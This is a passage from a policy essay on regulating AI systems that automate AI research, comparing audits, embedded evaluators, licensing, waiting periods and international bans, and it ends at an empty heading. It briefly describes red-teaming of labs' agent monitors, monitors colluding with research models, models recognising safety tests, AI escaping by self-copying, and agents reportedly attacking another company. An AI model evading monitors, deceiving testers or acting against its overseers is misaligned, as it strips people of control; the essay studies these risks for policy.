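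In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. A company whose models are rebuilding its research process from month to month would seem to need AAL-3, so the audits they recommend for now are too weak for recursive self-improvement. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the company makes a material change. That is sensible, but if a company changes its models constantly, the conclusions might lapse almost as soon as the auditors reach them.

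Cost is a weaker objection. The state laws begin to treat a developer as large at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of that. Ball puts the average cost of a public company's financial audit at under 0.1 percent of revenue. For the biggest developers, even an AAL-3 audit would cost very little compared with a single training run.

### Evaluators inside the company

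Anthropic has promised outsiders access that resembles AAL-3 in some respects. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They are to check whether Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and the processes that train them. For recursive self-improvement, access to the training processes matters most. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

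Amodei cites a precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But those supervisors answer to a public authority, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators. Amodei names METR as one suitable group. METR used to be wary of such a role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

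Short visits suggest what evaluators could find with inside access. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had done the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. Someone testing only the public version of a model could not have examined these systems.

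Evaluators might inspect every model and document and still overlook whether the staff understand them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test of that understanding. An embedded auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff may not use AI to answer. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, and know the main results well. They need not explain behaviour that nobody in the field can explain. If they fail, they must pause development of that piece, and any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme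 for frontier AI that makes continued work depend on such a test.

### Who pays the auditors and who lets them in

An auditor that depends on a company has a reason to be lenient with it. Credit rating agencies took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark add that the agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally supervised them. The Illinois rule against financial interests doesn't solve this, because an auditor with no shares in the developer still wants to be rehired next year.

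There is good evidence that changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a plant was within the legal limit when it wasn't. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on a random selection of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

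AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the central pool fairly easily. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, while two smoke readings would be similar. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay, but they do not yet recommend one. Regulators would also have few auditors to assign, since only a few hundred people work full time on this kind of evaluation.

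Changing who pays auditors would still leave companies in control of access. Evaluators who want to see a company's next model have a reason to soften their report on the current one. A company can also show evaluators evidence and then withhold it from everyone else, as Anthropic did when it redacted what METR had found most useful. Legislators could address many of these problems by giving auditors a right of entry, requiring that the unredacted report go to a public body, and forbidding companies to dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

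Supporters of audits have interests of their own. Ball discloses that he advises an AI auditing institute without pay and owns a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with staff of several organisations that could expect work if audits became compulsory. Their arguments may still be right, but Ball himself warns that verifiers could be captured by the industry, or could join it in lobbying for rules that keep new companies out.

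### Whether disclosure can stop anything

A dangerous project can continue even after an honest audit. California's Office of Emergency Services may read an alarming summary, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt the work. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005 percent. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, which is large enough that its directors would discuss it.

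SB 53 binds a company to its published framework, but the company can rewrite the framework without official approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer about to cross one of its own limits can therefore relax that limit and accept some bad publicity.

Bad publicity is sometimes enough to change how companies behave. After Congress made American factories publish their releases of toxic chemicals, the reported amounts fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, although other rules and changes in reporting explain part of the decline. Neighbours and journalists could look up a factory and compare it with others. The Californian law keeps summaries of internal use confidential, so it gives up much of this pressure in the area where outsiders know least. Insurers could also apply pressure. Ball suggests that they might cover a developer only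 if it passes verification. That would work for ordinary losses, but no insurer could cover the worst outcomes.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. In the mild case of Ball's own forecasts, a company would produce six to twelve noticeably better models between yearly audits. In his extreme case, the whole transition to superintelligence could fit between two audits. Embedded evaluators would notice much sooner, but Amodei describes their role as checking, assessing and reporting, so someone would still have to act on the report within days. The Institute for Law & AI asks governments to create the necessary legal authorities in advance, while Ball proposes no power to stop the research.

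## The case for licensing and public supervision

Supporters of licensing want a public authority to be able to stop research, a power Ball leaves out. A company would have to show the authority that its plan was safe before starting work. Under a disclosure law, officials have to find a problem first and then look for a way to act on it.

### The argument and its critics

The argument has five premises:

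1. Automated AI research could do harm that is enormous and impossible to undo.
2. Most of the people it would harm have no say in whether the research goes ahead.
3. Competition punishes any company that holds back.
4. Lawsuits and fines come too late to prevent such harm.
5. A public authority can judge the research well enough to prevent more harm than its own delays and mistakes cause.

A company should need a public authority's approval before it starts the riskiest research, and the authority should be able to stop that research later.

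One worry is that AI could cause irreversible harm. After a plane crash, regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type and find the fault, but an AI system that escaped its developer's control might copy itself to other computers, and nobody could be sure of recalling it. Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement might make a loss of control more likely. Salvaggio doubts that AI is becoming capable of such self-improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think most harms would spread slowly enough for society to respond.

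The public has no say in what happens inside an AI company, and few people deny this. Those who want faster progress reply that sick people have no say in regulatory delays either. That is true, but companies don't answer to either group, which is if anything a reason to let an elected government weigh the interests of both.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also described a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that rivals soon take more interest in the practice. This may work for practices that are cheap to copy. It is less likely to persuade a company to hold back a model for three months while its rivals sell theirs, and Amodei now wants a law. Karpf (2026),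 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

The claim that lawsuits come too late applies mainly to the worst outcomes, because companies can pay damages for smaller ones. People who think the worst outcomes are very unlikely can therefore reasonably rely on the courts.

Supporters of licensing usually take the last premise for granted, but even people who agree about the danger dispute it. Ball thinks officials cannot yet write good standards for automated research. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article favouring private verifiers, concedes that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. Supporters of prohibition can accept the other four premises and conclude that officials should not license research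 that nobody can judge.

Politicians and campaigners in Washington usually make the simpler argument that companies should not write their own rules. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations, including Consumer Reports, asked for binding standards set by government (ARI, 2026). They also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

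### How the idea developed

Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 is the best-known endorsement of licensing. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He suggested testing, among other things, whether a model could copy itself and escape.

Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that they spread quickly, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model. They wanted governments to set standards, make developers register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly by requiring a licence to release a powerful model or even to develop one.

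The political mood then turned against regulation, as the think tank CSIS describes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, but a few senators kept pursuing the idea. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which never passed, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* was more cautious. According to the text on Congress.wiki, officials would first have tested advanced systems, including for the ability to automate AI development, and then used the results to recommend licensing requirements.

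Amodei came to support binding rules later than Altman. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic had backed only transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. By June 2026, he thought the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had settled the question. He proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA, with the power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests.

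### How a licence would work

Suppose a company wants its AI agents to design and run most of the experiments for its next model. No country has a detailed licence for this, but nuclear, drug and aviation regulators use versions of the following steps:

1. The company applies. It describes the agents, what they may do without asking, how much computing power they may use and who can shut them down.
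2. It submits evidence of safety, such as tests for scheming and the results of outsiders' attempts to defeat its monitoring. The authority's own staff repeat some of the tests.
3. The authority refuses the licence or grants it with conditions. It might limit the agents' computing budget and require a named person to approve every change to the successor.
4. Inspectors read the logs and question staff to check that the company keeps to the conditions. They might work inside the company, as embedded evaluators do.
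5. The company records minor changes and gets fresh approval before it makes major ones.
6. If the company breaks a condition, or a new danger appears, the authority suspends the licence.
7. The company can appeal to somebody independent of the authority.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the secretary of commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could request a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to a federal court in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

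### Research that changes every week

Approving changes is the hardest step to apply to AI research. American nuclear operators can alter a plant without asking the regulator if the change meets written criteria, such as raising the chance of an accident by no more than a minimal amount. This works because a reactor stays much the same for decades and engineers can calculate what a new pump will do. An AI company may change its code, training data and agents every week, and often nobody can predict the effect of a change without trying it.

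If a company made one major change a week and the authority reviewed them one at a time, taking 30 days for each, it would finish about 12 of the year's 52 reviews. Hiring more reviewers would clear the backlog, but each decision would still arrive a month after the request. By then the company would have either stood idle or moved on to a different plan.

Exempting minor changes creates another problem, because they can add up to a large improvement. If a company needs approval only for changes that improve a model's research ability by more than 10 percent, fifty changes of 2 percent each would make the model 2.7 times as good at research (1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7) without a single review. The authority would therefore have to limit the total change since its last approval as well as the size of each step.

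A licensing authority could also approve the research process instead of each change. The Food and Drug Administration similarly lets makers of medical devices that contain AI submit a plan of future changes and how they will test them. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. AI researchers can't list their changes in advance, because they are looking for improvements that nobody has thought of yet. But an authority could limit the results, such as how quickly a model's capabilities may grow, and leave the methods to the company. It would then need a reliable way to measure those results.

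### Approval without a licensing law

Reports in mid-2026 described the US government as authorising powerful models before their release. Congress has passed no law requiring this, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 made federal review of new models voluntary. But the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, because of a reported vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that the government had to improvise with legal powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

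The practice seems to have continued after the summer. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The United States therefore appears to have some of the substance of licensing, but no statute specifying what a company must prove, how long officials may take or how to appeal. After what happened to Fable, companies may well treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

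### The current proposals

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI and Amodei have proposals of their own.

| Proposal | Who examines the company | What officials could stop | Provision on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Models that fail federal standards or seem too dangerous | Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |
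| MONITOR Act | Independent private verifiers | Any release without approval | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent private verifiers | Dangerous models | No direct limit |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Federal evaluators, before release | Nothing | Evaluators would monitor progress towards it |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Releases and internal training runs | Waiting period before a new model works on the next |

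Hashim and colleagues call only the MONITOR Act a full licensing regime. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. But the approval he proposes applies when a company releases a model, so it would not cover the company's internal use of the model before release.

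The SAFE AI Act covers more of the research itself. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before releasing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

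The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill was signed, which would be July 2028 if Trump signed it in January 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives median forecasts in 2027 for the first AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Even if those forecasts are a year too early, such an AI would arrive at about the same time as the rules meant to control it.

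The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the July version for licensing private verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. The verifiers judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if the company follows it. This is close to the system of private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. The July version would also have stopped states from adding certain obligations, but none of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

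OpenAI asked in June 2026 for federal evaluators to monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. Under its plan, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a company could also release a model if CAISI missed a deadline, so how well the requirement worked would depend on CAISI's staffing. The plan is much weaker than the licence Altman requested in 2023 and closer to the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, that bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems.

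Amodei's five principles of November 2026 are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". Companies would have to assess a frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release. To pace the frontier, an agency would stop any model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this combination "close to a license to train". In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers limits based on capability levels because they reward companies for making their models safer.

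The principles are an outline, and Anthropic's record in drafting legislation is mixed. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would be better for lawmakers who like Amodei's principles to write the bill themselves.

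### The waiting period

A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a new model and using it for research on the next one. It makes research that changes every week easier to supervise, because officials don't have to decide whether a particular model is safe. They only have to check when the company finished it and what the company has used it for since. The delay also gives testers time to find flaws before the model starts writing its successor's code.

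Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. During those 14 days, the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Safety and security teams may still use the model, as Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) explains. Häggström finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. The difference between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect if competition punishes restraint, since a company can accept a longer wait when its rivals have to wait too.

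A wait of 60 days doesn't delay progress by 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *T* days sets the company back by

T × (1 − 1/s) days.

A 60-day wait sets research back by 12 days if the new model would speed it up by a quarter, and by 30 days if the model would double its speed. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, and more effect once each generation speeds up the work sharply.

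Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total effect of waiting periods using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They found that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. These figures depend on a speculative model of how automated research will develop, but the reason for the small effect is sound. A waiting period is more useful as time for testing than as a way to slow the whole field.

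California may be the first to test the idea. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which combines a waiting period with a cap on the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research. The bill doesn't yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. The wait starts when a company last changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company that retrained its model every week would have to keep one version unchanged for the whole period before using it for research.

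Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they found several ways around it. The wait covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and training methods are improving so fast that a new model below that limit might beat older, larger ones. A start-up could also use a big developer's new model for research without waiting, and the developer might then obtain the results. Independent checks on how companies report their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lawmakers could fix these gaps, but covering smaller models would subject more companies to the rule.

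### Delay and reliance on one agency

Every licensing law has to settle what happens when the authority misses its deadline. OpenAI's plan would let the company proceed, which puts the public at risk if the authority is understaffed, whereas an ordinary licence makes the company wait, however slow the authority is. Waiting is the better default for research that might do irreversible harm, but it gives the government a duty to hire enough reviewers. Drug regulation shows that more money can speed up reviews. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. Even 14 months would be far too slow for AI research, so an AI authority would need staff who knew a company's systems before it applied.

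A mistake by a single agency can also affect everyone. If the agency accepted a safety test that models had learned to recognise, every licensed company might rely on the same faulty result. The agency would also hold secrets from all the leading developers, making it an obvious target for spies.

Several private verifiers would spread the first risk, but they might compete to be lenient, and few exist. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. The secrets are harder to protect, though inspectors could examine most of them on the company's premises without taking copies away.

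A licence also should not be the only check on a company. If approval protected a company from lawsuits, one mistaken approval would remove its remaining financial reason to be careful. Amodei wants liability to continue alongside regulation and would let states go further than federal law in most areas. Both would let others act when the federal agency got something wrong.

### Small and open developers

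The burden on small companies depends mainly on where the law sets its threshold. SB 27 applies its main limits only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, which excludes nearly every start-up. Amodei's principles would likewise cover only companies at or near the frontier. A high threshold resolves most of the complaint about paperwork, but it encourages large developers to move research into smaller companies. A law could reduce this by making a developer responsible for research that others do on its behalf, without requiring every start-up that uses its model to get a license.

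Open developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, have a stronger objection. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once thousands of people have copied a model, the company can't recall it or make them follow the conditions of its licence. A law requiring continuing control over the most capable models would therefore in practice forbid their open release. That might be justified for a model able to automate AI research, but supporters of licensing should defend it as a restriction on open publication. They could exempt less capable open models, which add little to what rivals can already do.

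### Power in the hands of the state

A government that can refuse a licence can use that power for other purposes. It might favour a company whose owner supports the president, punish a critic, or demand help with surveillance in return for approval. Supporters of licensing worry about private companies gaining power that no institution can check, so they should also worry about governments misusing the power to license.

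The Fable case suggests that the danger remains even without a licensing law, because officials can use powers written for other purposes. A statute can narrow those powers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, and Congress would have received a copy of each order. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

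These protections are useful but incomplete. All three current bills place the regulator in the Department of Commerce, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Judges also tend to defer to the executive when it cites national security, which it could do in almost any dispute about frontier AI. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the regulator to publish reasons for each decision and to hold government contractors to the same conditions as other companies.

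## The case for prohibiting a closed loop by international agreement

A regulator with the power to stop research still has to notice a problem, decide what it means and get an order to the company. Supporters of prohibition think there may be no time for this once AI can improve its successors without people. They want governments to agree in advance that nobody may close the loop.

### Running out of time

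Suppose the first generation of a closed loop takes *T* weeks, and each later generation takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before. After *n* generations, the time left for all the generations still to come is

T × rⁿ / (1 − r) weeks.

If the first generation takes eight weeks and each new one takes half as long as the last, the first three take 14 weeks and all the rest together take two. A supervisor who needed two weeks to respond could not respond in time to a flaw that first appeared in the fourth generation. These numbers are invented, and no real loop could keep halving its generation time forever, because experiments take computing time. But even if every generation took at least a day, four would finish during those two weeks.

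Even at today's pace, a company may take days to learn what its own AI is doing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, and that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before. By OpenAI's own account, it found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The agents weren't improving themselves, so the incident doesn't show that progress can run away.

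Supporters of licensing could answer that automated safeguards can stop an AI system. Ginns and colleagues would make an AI researcher act only through a gateway, ordinary software that records every action and can halt any of them. AI monitors would watch the work and could freeze it at once, but only a person on a review panel outside the company could restart it. When Ginns and colleagues tested the design against five theoretical incidents, it stopped three before they took effect. That would be a decent result for ordinary accidents, but it is worrying if a single failure could be irreversible. They concede that a monitor capable enough to check everything may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it.

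Under a ban, inspectors would only have to establish that a company had taken people out of the loop, without having to recognise a dangerous model. How much this advantage matters depends on how sharply research accelerates. If gains fade from one generation to the next, as they do in Burtsev's model when R is below 1, a supervisor has plenty of time and there is little reason to go beyond licensing.

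### What campaigners want to stop

If a company's AI agents design and run nearly all its experiments, but a committee of people approves each new model, a ban on AI improving itself without human approval would let the company continue. A limit on recursive self-improvement might force it to give its agents less to do. A halt to frontier development would stop it from building a better model, even if people did all the work.

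The ban on unapproved self-improvement comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing that March, says that no AI system should be able to replicate or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so the rule would still apply if a company's AI trained a different model. The statement also proposes red lines on seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving regulators.

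*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, by the research group FAR.AI, lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto among the signatories. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". That does not commit the Chinese government to anything, but it suggests that the government might consider the idea.

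Because the scientists wrote "should be able to", a company might cross the line by building a model that can improve itself, even if it never lets the model do so. Under that reading, the rule could forbid far more than a closed loop.

The Future of Life Institute asked for more in September 2026. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement published on 24 September, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also called for licensing, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. Four days later, Brakel asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe, and credited the demand to the UN human rights chief, Volker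 Türk. A halt is a different demand from a limit, and neither Aguirre nor Brakel specified in these statements whether he meant recursive self-improvement in the prosaic or the maximalist sense.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The nonprofits asked the court to bar these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They separately asked it to bar the companies from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable systems. The second request is stricter than the Beijing red line, because human approval of the finished model might not make the research lawful.

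The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's admission to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits say the companies have already harmed them by forcing them to divert resources from other work, Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

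No court had ruled on the case by 13 November. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens. A judge would have to halt work across much of an industry based largely on predictions. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, leaving Chinese developers and any new American start-up free to continue. But a lawsuit can have effects before a ruling. After Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny.

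### What governments have put in writing

On 21 September 2026, a group of national leaders and ministers published a joint statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
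3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Lawrence Wong of Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

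The leaders never mentioned recursive self-improvement or asked anyone to halt anything. Their statement that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control" sounds close to the Beijing red line, but their testing request concerns deployment and may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The proposed institution would be more useful to supporters of a ban, because a body that can verify compliance and convene states could later oversee a treaty. But the five frontier developers that signed the White House accord are all American, so the signatories of the call have little direct power over them.

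Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met twice that autumn. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

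The second meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, added less. In the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi urged both countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but the account records no agreement on AI. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. The reported agreement also concerns weapons, not AI research.

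Nothing the two governments have published limits AI research. According to Aguirre, Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He still rejected global regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

### Checking that a person approved

It is much harder for inspectors to verify that a person approved an experiment than to count missiles. A data centre can draw the same power and run the same code with or without that approval, and knowing the location of every chip in a country wouldn't tell an inspector who had approved what.

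The problem looks manageable inside a company that cooperates. In the scheme Ginns and colleagues propose, the gateway would write each action to a tamper-evident record, and someone outside the company would keep a copy. Inspectors could compare each approval with the action that followed it and question the person who gave it. But a company or government that wanted to cheat could run a second project without a gateway, and inspectors would first have to find it. Brakel therefore wants countries to invest in hardware verification, technology that confirms from the chips themselves what they are doing. That might expose a large secret training run, but it would be less useful for proving that a person had read a proposal.

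The Beijing red line is the most modest demand but in some ways the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to tell a lawful training run from an unlawful one that looked the same. Under a complete halt, any large training run for a better model would be a violation, whoever directed it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, and smaller runs are easier to hide.

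Defenders of the red lines reply that developers should carry the burden of proof. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a later IDAIS proposal, agreed in Venice in 2024, that would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross the lines. A company that couldn't do so would have to stop, even if no inspector had caught it doing anything wrong. This is a good answer for projects the authorities know about, but not for secret ones. The Beijing statement suggests that developers could offer rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. If authorities insisted on proofs for an entire research operation, they might end up banning far more than closed loops.

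### Approval as a formality

If AI agents propose 1,000 changes a week and three people each spend 40 hours reviewing them, each change gets about seven minutes. The reviewers would probably come to depend on the AI's own summaries, and the company could truthfully report that people had approved every change even though the AI had made nearly all the decisions.

Ginns and colleagues would reserve human attention for the changes that matter most. Before a project began, researchers would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. Anything hard to reverse, including changes to the next model's training process or to the tests used to judge it, would need a written case and a person's approval. Creating or promoting a successor would always need human approval. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes fell into the higher tiers, the three reviewers could spend 12 hours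 on each. The sorting is the weak point of this scheme, as with a licence that exempts minor changes.

Inspectors could also test the reviewers. They could slip flawed proposals into the queue, much as airport security sends staff through checkpoints with fake weapons, and count how many the reviewers caught. They could check how often reviewers reject proposals, or question them about work they had approved. The Beijing statement requires "assistance" as well as approval, which may also help, since someone who has worked on a model is more likely to understand it than someone who has only approved it.

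A reviewer who works for the company still has a reason to say yes, because each refusal slows the company relative to its rivals. If a public official gave the approval instead, the ban would look a lot like licensing. The main difference would be that a national licensing authority could one day allow a company to close the loop, whereas a treaty would forbid this unless the other parties agreed to change the rule.

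### If one developer stays out

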